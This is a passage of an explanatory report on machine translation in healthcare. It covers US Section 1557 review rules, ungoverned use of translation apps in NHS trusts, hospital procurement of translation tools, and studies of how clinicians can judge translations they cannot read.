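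A sheet that stops one tablet and starts another at half the dose almost certainly needs a qualified translator's review, because it is technical and accuracy is essential. But the same section of the rules also requires language assistance to be timely, so a hospital that sends a carefully reviewed translation four days later has arguably still failed the patient. HHS asked in 2022 whether it should allow limited use of machine translation in urgent circumstances, but the final regulation has no such exception. The letter partly fills this gap. If an ambulance crew has no other way to communicate, HHS considers it potentially reasonable to use the software immediately and have a qualified translator check the output as soon as practicable. An ordinary evening discharge probably doesn't qualify, especially if the hospital can reach an interpreter by telephone.

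An insurer might refuse to pay for a scan and send the member a letter with a deadline to appeal. The letter affects rights and benefits, so a qualified translator must review any machine translation of it. A mistake in the deadline could make the member miss the chance to appeal. But the review requirement applies only if the insurer uses machine translation. Another provision requires denials, like discharge papers, to include a notice in English and at least 15 other languages that language help is free. An insurer could send the denial in English with that notice and offer an interpreter to anyone who calls. Whether this is enough depends on the general duty to take "reasonable steps". HHS accepted in 2022 that having an interpreter read a generic brochure aloud might be enough, but a denial matters much more than a brochure. Even so, the review requirement gives a cautious insurer a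 reason to translate less.

In all these cases the provider or insurer decides whether a trigger applies, without needing approval beforehand or involving the affected person. This is most troubling for the denial, because an insurer saves money when a member fails to appeal. HHS can judge the decision afterwards, and must then give substantial weight to the nature and importance of the communication to the patient. It also considers how effective the provider's written language procedures are.

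### Proving that review took place

The provision does not require a provider to record the review, and a finished translation does not show whether anyone checked it. A convincing record would include the English original, the raw machine output and the version the patient received. It would also name the software and the reviewer, cite evidence of the reviewer's qualifications, and show that the review was finished before the patient received the text. If nobody reviewed a text, the provider would need a note explaining why the provision did not require a review.

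The raw machine translation is the record a hospital is most likely to discard, but it is the best evidence of what the reviewer did, since a signature shows only that the reviewer approved the final version. If an earlier test found errors in most Somali sections, and a translator then approved a hundred Somali drafts without changing a word, either the software has improved enormously or nobody read the drafts properly.

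Patients don't see these records. The provision doesn't require the provider to tell them that software was involved, although California has its own notice rule for some AI-written messages. Providers could inform patients by using the labels in ASTM F2575-23, a standard for translation services from the standards organisation ASTM International. "Unedited machine translation" means that no human translator has corrected the software's output, while "bilingually reviewed translation" means that someone competent in both languages has compared the translation with the original. This comparison can catch errors that are hard to notice in a fluent translation, such as a wrong dose.

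Section 1557 does not require these labels, but they would be a useful addition to the rule, which requires a translator to "review" a text without specifying how. A hospital could print "unedited machine translation" on a low-risk leaflet in the reader's language, along with how to ask for help. The other label describes a process and does not guarantee the result, and most readers cannot check whether the label is true, just as they cannot check the translation.

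### What review costs and what it misses

The rule's strength is that someone who can spot mistakes must check the text before anyone relies on it. One objection is that review further delays translations that already arrive too late.

Supporters of the rule can reply that correcting a machine draft is faster than translating from scratch, as the Boston test found. This is a good reply if the alternative is a fully human translation, which the rules otherwise require whenever translation is necessary, but a weaker one if the patient could have the raw output immediately. The rule does not require hospitals to have a qualified translator on call, so if none works at weekends, a patient may have to wait until Monday for even a few minutes of editing.

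Reviewers also have to fix enough of the draft's errors. With Somali drafts like those in the Seattle test, reviewers who introduced no new errors would have to repair about six in seven of the faulty sections to match professionals translating from scratch. In Spanish, the software had no more faulty sections than the professionals, so every repair would be an improvement on professional work. The same rule therefore gives much better protection in one language than in another. A hospital could measure that protection by having a second translator check a sample of reviewed sheets, but the rule does not require this.

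Providers generally pay for the work themselves. Youdelman and de Kervor note that Medicare and most private insurers don't reimburse language services, while 18 states reimburse some of them under Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and its counterpart for children. They also cite a 2017 study, which estimated that easier access to interpreters reduced readmissions and saved a hospital about $161,000 a month after paying for the interpreters. They add that 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved language barriers cost more than $5 million in total. These figures are mainly about spoken interpretation, so they are weak evidence that reviewing written translations pays for itself.

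### Live speech

It is unclear whether the provision applies to a phone app that translates a conversation aloud. In its 2022 proposal, HHS described machine translation as including speech-based tools that help patients and clinicians communicate, but in the 2024 letter it defined the term as automated translation that is "text based". Youdelman and de Kervor read the rule as covering both speech and text. Many apps turn speech into text, translate the text and read the result aloud, so the 2024 definition may cover them anyway.

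If the rule covers speech, a provider can hardly comply with it during a conversation. Having a translator check each sentence before the patient hears it would delay every exchange, and a qualified person listening to the call might as well interpret it themselves. Checking a transcript afterwards could reveal a misunderstanding about a dose, but by then the patient may have acted on it.

In the most important cases, where interpretation is necessary, a separate provision requires the provider to offer a qualified interpreter free of charge, whether or not it also has an app. Patients may decline language assistance, but a provider that offers them only software has not met this requirement. In emergencies, the rules let an untrained adult or even a child interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives. They contain no matching exception for software, although HHS allows for one in its letter.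 The regulation is therefore more explicit about when a hospital may use a child to interpret than about when it may use an app, which is hard to defend now that some apps probably translate better than a child.

### The legal position in December 2026

The review requirement appears to remain in force, although the law around it has changed a good deal. The official online code still contained the requirement unchanged on 20 July 2026, and no later proposal to replace it is known.

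In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. Youdelman and de Kervor argue that it does not affect hospitals' duties under civil rights law. The order applies to federal agencies, and does not require even them to stop producing documents in other languages. Some agencies have nonetheless reduced what they expect of other organisations. AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) records that the Department of Homeland Security cited the order when it withdrew its language guidance for organisations it funds. HHS withdrew or disavowed several of its own civil rights documents in *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026), but not the 2024 letter on translation.

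In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rules that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity on 22 October 2025. HHS's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on language access among the provisions affected. HHS confirmed that the rest of the rules remain in force, and its Office for Civil Rights said in a June 2026 press release that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination by national origin.

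A July 2026 change to HHS's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 may matter more in the long run. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS removed disparate-impact liability from the regulations, meaning liability for practices that harm a group without any intent to discriminate. Failing to translate usually falls into this category, because a hospital can neglect its Vietnamese-speaking patients unintentionally. In its *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI*, HHS had based the duty to provide language access partly on the Title VI regulations on discriminatory effects.

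LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not repeal the Section 1557 rule. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI. A hospital facing enforcement could argue that Section 1557 now prohibits only intentional discrimination and that HHS had no power to require translation review. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, but the Mississippi court did strike down the rule's gender-identity provisions because HHS had exceeded its authority under the statute.

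The rules on language access have also changed with the administration before. The 2016 rules required reasonable steps for "each" person with limited English proficiency. HHS dropped the word "each" in 2020 and restored it in 2024.

A patient who believes a provider has broken the rules can complain to the Office for Civil Rights, which can investigate, seek a voluntary settlement or take enforcement action. Youdelman and de Kervor say that patients can also sue in certain circumstances. Providers with 15 or more employees must also have their own grievance procedure. The office still acts on failures of communication. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the emergency care of a deaf patient, though that was a disability case and did not involve translation software.

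Complaints are a poor way to find bad translations. A deaf patient knows when the hospital has provided no sign language interpreter, but a patient given a fluent mistranslation of a discharge sheet has no reason to complain. Compliance reviews, which the office can start without a complaint, are better suited to the problem. However, an investigator would need to see the raw machine translation and the reviewer's corrections, and the rule does not require hospitals to keep either.

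## Translation apps in English hospitals that nobody formally approved

England has no equivalent of the American duty to have a qualified translator check machine translations. Its state-funded hospitals belong to National Health Service (NHS) trusts, public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances or mental health services. The MP Robin Walker told a registered interpreter in a 2023 letter, which appears in NRPSI's *NHS Update* (2024), that the Department of Health and Social Care "does not make policy or issue ..." on translation in the NHS. Trusts arrange their own translators and interpreters, so each trust also has to decide whether a translation app is good enough for its patients, though most appear never to have done so.

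### What the trusts reported and what researchers found

The University of Surrey's *Translation Services and Technologies in the NHS* (2025) gives the results of a freedom of information request, which obliges a public body to disclose information it has on record. Researchers sent the request to all 210 trusts in England in August and November 2023, and 187 replied. All but two of those used professional translators or interpreters. Their answers about machine translation were less reassuring:

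| Trusts (out of 187) | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 47 (25%) | Trusts that answered yes when asked whether they used machine translation in any way |
| 141 (75%) | Trusts whose websites had machine translation, according to the researchers |
| 28 (15%) | Trusts with a formal policy that approves, prohibits or regulates it |
| 10 (5%) | Trusts that supplied a policy mentioning it specifically |
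| 9 (5%) | Trusts that had completed a risk assessment of it |
| 8 (4%) | Trusts with any kind of training in its use |
| 37 (20%) | Trusts with a line of accountability to follow if it caused harm |

Only 47 trusts answered yes, although 141 had machine translation on their websites. A translation button on a website should have counted as use "in any way", so at least 94 trusts should have answered yes but did not. Whoever handled the request may have thought only of apps on the wards, or may not have known that a colleague had added the button. Hibbs and colleagues, who tested the Bengali cancer booklets, advise healthcare organisations that offer unchecked machine translation through such tools to add a disclaimer in the patient's language.

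The 28 trusts with a formal policy have not necessarily approved machine translation, because the question also covered policies that forbid it. Another 52 trusts said the question did not apply, probably because they believed nobody there used the software. The 37 trusts with a line of accountability cited general arrangements, such as incident reports, complaints teams and translation suppliers, none of them specific to machine translation. These arrangements depend on someone noticing the error, so they can easily miss a fluent mistranslation.

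### How an app arrives without a decision

A nurse who opens Google Translate on her own phone leaves no record for the trust to disclose. Lucas Nunes Vieira of the University of Bristol therefore surveyed staff for the Chartered Institute of Linguists' *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (2024). Of 2,520 professionals, 33% had used machine translation at work, most often when talking to someone in person. More than 80% worked in health or social care, and the rest in legal services, emergency services and the police. Over half reported using personal devices for it, 72% had never heard machine translation mentioned in workplace training, and only 15% said their employer recommended it. The respondents may not be typical of all staff, but a large trust employs thousands of people, so even a much lower rate would mean that someone in almost every trust uses these tools.

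In a hypothetical case, a man who speaks only Romanian comes into an emergency department at two in the morning with chest pain, and no interpreter is free until nine. The nurse tries an app, the man nods, and treatment goes ahead. A colleague does the same the next night because it seemed to work. Within a few months, the department has a translation service that nobody chose, tested or paid for. Each nurse acted reasonably, but no manager has compared the app with the alternatives, and nobody is responsible for withdrawing it if it translates Romanian badly.

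The alternatives to translation apps are often poor. Kirsty Clarke, associate chief nurse at Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals, says in Digital Health's *Doncaster and Bassetlaw pilots communication app for patients* that colleagues too often use gestures and mime to explain things such as why they need a urine sample. Lack of money is part of the problem. NHS England, which leads the service, says the NHS spends about £75.5 million a year on translation and interpreting, and estimates that meeting the need would cost £250 million to £300 million. Do Carmo (2025), in *Use of AI for Multilingual Communication in Public Services*, adds that staff have trouble scheduling interpreters, know little about the available options and hear exaggerated claims about what AI can do.

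Jess O'Dwyer of Pocketalk says in Digital Health's *NHSE warns that AI translation apps could impact patient safety* (2025) that staff use unapproved tools out of necessity. O'Dwyer has a commercial interest, since Pocketalk makes a handheld translation device, but independent research outside England found much the same. "It's mostly up to the staff to figure out what to use," one healthcare provider told interviewers for *Exploring the use of translation technologies to overcome language barriers*, a 2026 study of mental healthcare in several countries. An October 2026 survey, *Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings*, also found that many individuals used the tools but few institutions offered guidance.

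Vieira's respondents were very satisfied with the software, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because most of them probably could not read the other language. Staff do get some feedback in a conversation. If a nurse asks a patient to hold out his left arm and he does, the translation was good enough. But this check doesn't work for advice the patient would act on later, such as what to do if a fever starts the following week.

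Staff also use the tools for much more than simple requests. At a parliamentary meeting in June 2025, Vieira described NHS staff using machine translation for written consent forms, medicine doses and the most complex medical terms, where mistakes are most likely and most serious. Some used it to help enter information into permanent health records, where an error could affect later treatment. Federico Federici of University College London cited an example from research on cancer information in which software had turned an instruction not to stay at home with a fever into an instruction to stay at home.

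Free tools also raise a privacy problem, because they typically send whatever the user enters to outside servers. *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare* quotes Google's statement that it analyses usage of Google Translate to improve the service. A nurse who types in a diagnosis may therefore disclose it to a company that has no contract with the hospital.

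### What patients told National Voices

In late 2024 the NHS commissioned National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities, to study the experience of six marginalised communities in England. The coalition's *Community Languages, Translation and Interpreting Services* reports that language barriers too often led to long delays in diagnosis and care, and in some cases to treatment without consent.

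National Voices gives no figure for how often this happened, and the barriers included missing interpreters as well as bad translations. The finding is therefore evidence against the existing service as a whole, but it doesn't show that apps make the service worse. Do Carmo links harm to machine translation more directly. He cites reports of deaths, serious injuries and surgery without proper consent where staff had relied on it and communicated badly. His summary also gives no number of cases, and it doesn't separate the software's errors from other failures.

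Patients can also be harmed when there is no translation at all. NHS England describes a child from a Romanian-speaking family who needed an MRI scan under general anaesthetic. The family had spoken interpretation, but the trust sent appointment letters only in English because its booking system could not produce them in other languages. The parents understood the date, time and place but not that the child had to fast, so the hospital cancelled the scan. It then lost the referral, which caused an 11-week delay, and cancelled the scan again because the child had still not fasted. The scan took place the next day, and the child later died of cancer. Investigators did not suggest that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented the death. Even a mediocre machine translation of the letter might have told the parents that the child had to fast, but a translation that reversed the instruction would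 not have helped.

National Voices recommended that patients have a choice in how they communicate with the health service, that staff record that choice, and that translated personal letters become normal. It also wanted better regulation of translation quality. Improvised use of an app offers little choice, because a patient who refuses it may have no other way to speak to the doctor. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* suggests that families ask where their information goes and request another form of translation if Google Translate makes them uncomfortable, but they would probably have to use Google Translate to ask.

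### From avoiding apps to approving them

An older NHS document advised against automated services such as Google Translate because "there is no assurance of the quality of the translations". It was written for people who commission interpreting and translation in primary care, such as family doctors' surgeries, so a hospital could reasonably argue that it didn't apply there. When the University of Surrey researchers asked trusts about their policies, only one trust mentioned it. The guidance also didn't explain how the quality of a tool's translations could be assured, so staff had to either ignore the guidance or do without the tools.

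On 27 May 2025, NHS England published a new framework for translation and interpreting, in which it acknowledged that staff across the NHS already use AI translation apps widely. It recommends that each trust make a director accountable for the quality of these services, with oversight from a board committee, and use AI for interpreting only under a clearly defined policy and after a risk assessment. Following these recommendations would require a large change, since only nine trusts reported having a risk assessment in 2023.

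NHS England says surgeries should continue to use the primary care guidance alongside the framework. Yet one of the framework's own examples of good practice comes from surgeries around Frimley, in southern England, that used AI to translate appointment reminders into six languages. Bilingual NHS staff checked the translations, and the surgeries saved an English copy of each message in the patient's record. The surgeries reported that missed appointments fell and patients responded well. Those results suggest that the messages were understandable and useful, but they don't show how many errors the staff corrected or missed.

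NHS England also called for a national briefing on AI translation. It was meant to explain when AI is suitable and when staff should use an alternative such as a telephone interpreter, and to recommend reliable tools, allowing for differences in accuracy between languages. It would also cover who is responsible and who pays compensation if something goes wrong. In August 2026 the framework's web page still described the briefing as planned, and there is no sign that NHS England has published it since. Trusts therefore have instructions to govern these tools but no national advice on which ones are good enough.

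NHS England has moved faster on AI notetaking tools, which write up consultations for clinicians. It issued guidance in 2025 and launched a registry of suppliers in January 2026 (NHS England, 2026). Suppliers self-certify that they meet standards for safety, technology and data protection. This is a modest safeguard, but a doctor can at least read the notes and correct them. Translation apps have no such registry, even though the doctor usually cannot check the translation.

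### Which approval rules could apply

Two NHS standards cover the safety of health software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, how it could affect patients and what the organisation will do about it. For a translation app, one entry might be that the app leaves "not" out of an instruction about medicine. The organisation then sets out its evidence that the system is safe in a clinical safety case.

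NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* (2022) describes the standards as mandatory for publicly funded software that supports health or social care in England, influences the direct care of patients in real or near real time, and is not a medical device. The guidance doesn't mention translation, but an app that a trust buys for bedside conversations seems to meet every condition. But "mandatory" may overstate the duty, because the law, as quoted in NHS Digital's *Background*, requires health bodies to "have regard to" the standards.

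It is harder to say which safety standards cover a free app on a nurse's phone. The manufacturer's duty under DCB0129 takes effect mainly through procurement, because a health organisation must make sure that any system it buys complies. Nobody procures Google Translate for one conversation, and Google markets it as a general tool. DCB0160 arguably applies to a trust whose nurses rely on the app, because NHS Digital's *Terms and definitions* counts an organisation where people use a product for health purposes as a deployment organisation. But the trust's safety officer can't assess an app that nobody has reported using.

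The rules on medical devices are even less likely to cover a general translation app. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains that software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Being used in a hospital does not make it one. Software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device, but the same summarising software becomes one if the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and treatment planning.

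The MHRA does not discuss translation, but by the same reasoning Google Translate is probably not a medical device, and a specialised translation app would become one only if its manufacturer claimed a medical purpose for it. The comparison is imperfect because a clinician can review and correct the output in the MHRA's examples of products that only transcribe or summarise, but a doctor who speaks no Somali cannot do that with a Somali translation.

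These rules give trusts a reason to ignore their staff's use of free translation apps. A trust that buys an app has to appoint a safety officer, log the hazards and defend a safety case, but it avoids that work if it lets staff use a free app with patients that nobody has examined. The NHS is reviewing both standards, and the consultation advertised in NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* closed on 11 September 2026. The review could clarify whether a trust must assess software that its staff use but it didn't buy. Meanwhile, a trust can also apply the risk assessment in NHS England's framework to free apps.

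### Hospitals that chose a tool deliberately

Some health services have made the decision openly. Northern Ireland's Southern Trust issues translation devices to surgeries and emergency departments so that an initial consultation can go ahead when a patient arrives without an interpreter. An English nurse might use a translation app on a phone in much the same situation, but the Southern Trust has chosen the device and said what it is for.

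CardMedic, a British company, avoids much of the risk of live machine translation by preparing the wording in advance. Its app contains thousands of scripts that clinicians can show or play to patients in many languages. Professionals review the scripts before use, according to Digital Health. The app also connects users to live interpreters, which matters because a script cannot anticipate everything a patient might say in reply. Federici calls preparing translations in advance preventative translation, and argues that AI may be the only option for some urgent conversations but that hospitals have no excuse for leaving predictable documents untranslated.

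Doncaster and Bassetlaw introduced CardMedic in four services in October 2025, including maternity and an emergency department, and extended it across the trust that December for a 12-month pilot, which the trust's charity is funding. The evaluation will use feedback to measure patient experience, staff confidence and the quality of care. These measures are sensible, but staff and patients could both be satisfied with a translation that is wrong. The accuracy of the scripts depends on the earlier professional review, so a hospital considering the app should ask who reviewed each language and how.

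Stockport's hospital trust put CardMedic on 455 bedside devices across 20 wards in October 2025. The following September, its communications department reported that the system had been shortlisted for two national patient experience awards (Granger, 2026, *Improved translation services at Stockport NHS shortlisted for national patient experience awards*). The awards concern patients' experience of care, so being shortlisted does not show that the translations are accurate.

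Live translation is harder to test than a fixed script because the software has to handle whatever people say. An accent or a noisy ward can also cause an error before translation begins. A good score on written discharge sheets therefore doesn't show that the same software will work in a consultation. A doctor can ask the patient to repeat an instruction in their own words, but the answer comes through the same software, which may hide a misunderstanding or create one.

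Monash Health, a large public health service in Melbourne, is trying live translation in its hospitals and clinics with Heidi, a health technology company. Its *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* (2026) reports that 45% of the service's patients speak a language other than English at home. The tool will initially cover ten languages, and professional interpreters will remain, especially for complex care and sensitive conversations.

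Monash Health and Heidi are developing and evaluating the tool together. A developer's help is useful during a trial, but Heidi has an interest in a favourable result, so an independent assessment would carry more weight. The partners hope to improve safety, patient and staff experience, and shared decision-making. Their announcement already describes the tool as "clinical-grade", although the evaluation is still under way. It does not give an acceptance threshold, such as the number of serious errors that would end the trial in a particular language.

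St James's Hospital in Dublin is buying a tool instead of developing one. It hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, mostly in person and for less than an hour (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). The hospital asked companies for quotes by 22 July 2026 for software that staff could use in urgent situations and for quick questions about medical history in short appointments. The software had to be easy to use, translate well in a medical context and comply with European data protection law. The hospital planned to award the contract on cost and functionality.

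The hospital therefore decides whether the software is good enough, but Mc Donagh's account of the procurement documents mentions no test of translation quality. If there was none, the hospital may have to rely on the suppliers' claims and its staff's impressions. Some of the intended uses are risky, since even a quick question about allergies is dangerous to mistranslate. Testing would be quite manageable because five languages, Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish, accounted for about 70% of the interpreter bookings in 2025. St James's could ask interpreters it already hires to act out typical consultations in those languages, record what the software says, and count the errors that could change a patient's treatment.

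## Experiments in helping people judge a translation they cannot read

Interpreters can help a hospital test its translation software in advance, but they won't be present every time a doctor uses it. When they are absent, a doctor who cannot read the translation has to decide whether to give it to the patient. Researchers have developed several aids for that decision and tested them on doctors and members of the public.

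### How the aids work

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) examined translations of 647 sentences from emergency discharge instructions. One instruction was to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient had spoken to a kidney specialist, which in medical English means to stop taking it for now. Google Translate's Chinese version meant that the patient should keep taking it. The clinicians who assessed this error considered it potentially life-threatening.

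Quality estimation software learns from people's ratings of earlier translations. It takes the English and the Chinese and predicts a score, which a hospital might show as a label such as "most of the meaning is preserved". A low score would warn the doctor that something was wrong, but not that the problem was the medicine. Related software highlights the words in the translation that it identifies as errors, often in colours that indicate severity. The doctor would see a few Chinese characters in red without knowing what they meant.

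A language model can instead compare the two texts and write a short explanation in English. This is the easiest aid to use, but the doctor has to trust the model's account of a text she can't read. With back-translation, software translates the Chinese back into English and she compares the result with what she wrote, which leaves more of the judgment to her.

Question tables build on back-translation. In *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a language model breaks the original into separate facts and writes questions about them. It then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Asked what the patient should do with the kidney medicine, it might answer "hold it" from the original and "keep taking it" from the back-translation. When Ki and colleagues planted errors in translations of COVID-19 information, the overlap between the two sets of answers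 averaged 0.82 out of 1 for spelling mistakes and 0.50 for changes of meaning.

### When back-translation hides the error

Khoong and colleagues had bilingual translators put the Chinese instruction back into English. The result was "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor", and any doctor who had meant "stop" would notice the problem at once.

Now suppose the patient reads Spanish and software does the back-translation. Google Translate's Spanish version also had the patient keep the medicine. A Spanish verb such as *mantener* can mean "keep" or "hold", so the software could reasonably translate it back as "hold". The doctor would then see her own sentence, apparently confirmed, and give the patient a sheet as dangerous as before.

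A University of Arizona study, *Simple Patient Care Instructions Translate Best*, measured how often back-translation hid errors made by Google Translate in January 2016. Clinicians contributed 100 typical instructions, which the researchers used the software to translate into Spanish and back into English. Eight of the Spanish translations were unacceptable, but six of them came back as acceptable English, so back-translation revealed only two. The six it missed had complex sentences and medication instructions. In one, the Spanish was ambiguous about a dose, but the back-translated English was not.

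Ki and colleagues assumed that good software would rarely hide errors in this way, and would at worst add new ones that made users too cautious. That assumption is still doubtful, even though software has improved greatly since 2016. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, for example by weakening "must" to "should", and had a small language model translate the text back into English. Excluding errors that removed a condition, 87% of the planted errors were still visible in the English. After the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, that figure fell to 67%, and the figure for weakened obligations fell from 94% to 30%. The trained model often replaced the wrong instruction with the original one, and its scores for translation quality rose.

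This is a small proof of concept with one model, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold in hospitals. But hospitals adapt software to their own documents, as Seattle Children's did for Vietnamese. If a hospital used such software for back-translation, the software could restore the standard instruction in the same way, and the doctor would have no reason to suspect that it had.

### The 2023 experiment with doctors

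*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested quality estimation and back-translation on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions written in San Francisco, with Google's Chinese translations. The researchers had chosen sentences that were likely to cause trouble. Of the 28 translations, three bilingual doctors judged 13 inadequate and nine at least moderately risky for the patient.

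For each sentence, the doctors decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without help, then again with either a quality estimate (30 doctors) or a back-translation (35 doctors). A correct decision earned a fifth of a point for each level of confidence, and a wrong one lost the same amount. As a percentage of the maximum, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation but hardly changed with back-translation, going from 7.9 to 8.6.

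The results for individual sentences look very different:

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| A knee that surgeons had drained | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
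| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation caught the most dangerous errors far more reliably than the quality estimates did, partly because the software rated risky translations too highly. It gave two of the nine its best label and another five its middle one, which meant that most of the meaning had survived. A sentence about antibiotics can keep most of its meaning and still be dangerous if the missing part is the dose.

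Back-translation's advantage in catching dangerous errors may come partly from making doctors more cautious in general. It adds errors that can make a good translation look bad, and the doctors who used it did worse on adequate translations than those who had quality estimates. Too much caution is a problem because a doctor who rejected every translation would catch every dangerous error but leave every patient without a sheet. The doctors also rated their confidence in using back-translation at work at only 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for quality estimation.

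Mehandru and colleagues asked participants to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions to the patient, and to ignore legal requirements. Both assumptions make it easier to give the patient an imperfect translation. The translation and scoring software is now several generations old, so the percentages no longer apply to current tools. The experiment is still evidence that a doctor may do better with a text she can compare with the original herself than with a judgment of the translation's overall quality.

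### Four aids compared in 2025

*Should I Share this Translation?* tested the other aids alongside back-translation. It analysed the decisions of 72 English speakers in the US who knew little or no Spanish, 18 for each aid. They read 20 sentences about COVID-19 and decided whether each Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person. Bilingual annotators judged that half the translations needed review. Participants made each decision first without the aid and then with it.

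| Aid | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Good translations judged correctly with the aid | Bad translations judged correctly with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59% | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| Written explanation | 63% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 81% | 62% |
| Question table | 66% | 77% | 85% | 69% |

Highlighting was the only aid without a statistically significant benefit, which is unsurprising because the marked words were in Spanish. Participants who used question tables had the best final results, but they had also started ahead, and they improved no more than those who used back-translation. Even with a question table, participants approved about 31% of the bad translations.

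Written explanations helped people catch nearly as many bad translations as question tables did. But they also led participants to switch from a correct decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for back-translation and 8% for question tables. Participants still rated the explanations just as helpful. The explanations came from Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. Today's models would probably write more accurate ones, so this result is the most likely to have changed.

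An approval rate of 31% for bad translations is far too high for a hospital to replace its reviewers, but the aids could help it decide what a busy translator should check first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on English translations of classical Pali texts, using a sample with a high proportion of errors. If reviewers had checked only the 20% of passages whose back-translations matched the original least well, they would have seen 67% of the major errors. A simpler score without back-translation would have found 71%, and combining the two raised this only to 72.5%. A translator who checked discharge sheets in that order would find the worst ones sooner, but if they stopped after the first 20%, more than a quarter of the major errors would go unchecked.

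### Testing whether a translation gets the job done

These experiments all treat an expert's verdict on the translation as the right answer. Mohammed and colleagues instead ask whether the translation works for a particular task. When readers in their counting test thought a text described more than one person, a common cause was a change in the gender of the pronouns. If a text about an architect and "her" day later mentions "his" career, readers conclude that there are two people. Each sentence makes sense by itself, so the mistake may barely affect a quality score.

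Their other test used a version of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and war, in which players score points by holding territory with few armies. AI agents played all seven European powers. Four communicated in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and a translation model translated messages between the groups. Across 75 games, quality scores were poor predictors of how well the players coordinated. Some translation models added phrases such as "here is the translation". These additions were associated with much lower quality scores but made little difference to the game. "Disarmament" was mistranslated as "armament" 46 times. This error was almost unrelated to the quality score, but games with more of these errors had more conflicts.

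The correlation with conflict was modest, at 0.34, and human negotiators might have asked what the other side meant. Even so, the example shows why a hospital should care what readers do with a translation. It could ask Vietnamese-speaking volunteers to read a translated sheet and say which tablets they would take that evening, then compare their answers with what the doctor intended. The volunteers would not need to know English, though someone would have to translate their answers. Unlike studies in which bilingual professionals mark errors, this test would let people like the affected patients help judge the software.

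### Why most aids don't help the patient

Back-translation and question tables help the doctor because she knows what the sheet is supposed to say and can compare their English with her own. A patient who reads only Chinese cannot use a back-translation into English. *Should I Share this Translation?* acknowledges that its aids would have to change for recipients. Explanations would need to be in the recipient's language, and back-translation would no longer be suitable. A question table would depend on another machine translation of the original, which the recipient could not check either.

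Highlighting might work better for patients than it did for senders, because it marks words that patients can read. A patient could point to a highlighted dose and ask about it. The 2025 experiment did not test this, and Mehandru and colleagues also left the study of patients to future research.

Xiao and colleagues studied recipients in their experiment with museum visitors. Each visitor saw four translated messages and chose a picture for each, learning after every choice whether it was right. The middle two translations contained errors. Visitors who saw misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish. But even visitors who knew some Spanish were misled, and they were no less confident in their choices.

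Unlike the doctor, patients can notice when an instruction makes no sense in their own language. A 2010 study of pharmacy labels found that translation software sometimes left the English word "once" in a Spanish label, where *once* means eleven. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Accuracy of computer-generated, spanish-language medicine labels*, "once a day" became "eleven times per day". A pharmacist who reads only English might see nothing wrong with the familiar word, but a Spanish speaker might find the dose absurd and ask about it. Still, Pharmacy Times warns that the mistake could lead to an overdose if no pharmacist explains the label. And an instruction to keep taking kidney medicine sounds sensible, so the patient would have no reason to question it.

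### Teach-back

In teach-back, the patient explains in her own words what she is going to do, and the clinician corrects any misunderstanding. This checks whether she understood the message, whatever the source of a misunderstanding. If the kidney patient says she will take her usual tablet tonight, the doctor discovers the error without reading Chinese.

This tests the translated sheet only if the patient reads it before she answers. Otherwise she may correctly repeat what an interpreter has just told her and go home with written instructions to do the opposite. Her answer should also be relayed by an interpreter rather than by the software that translated the sheet.

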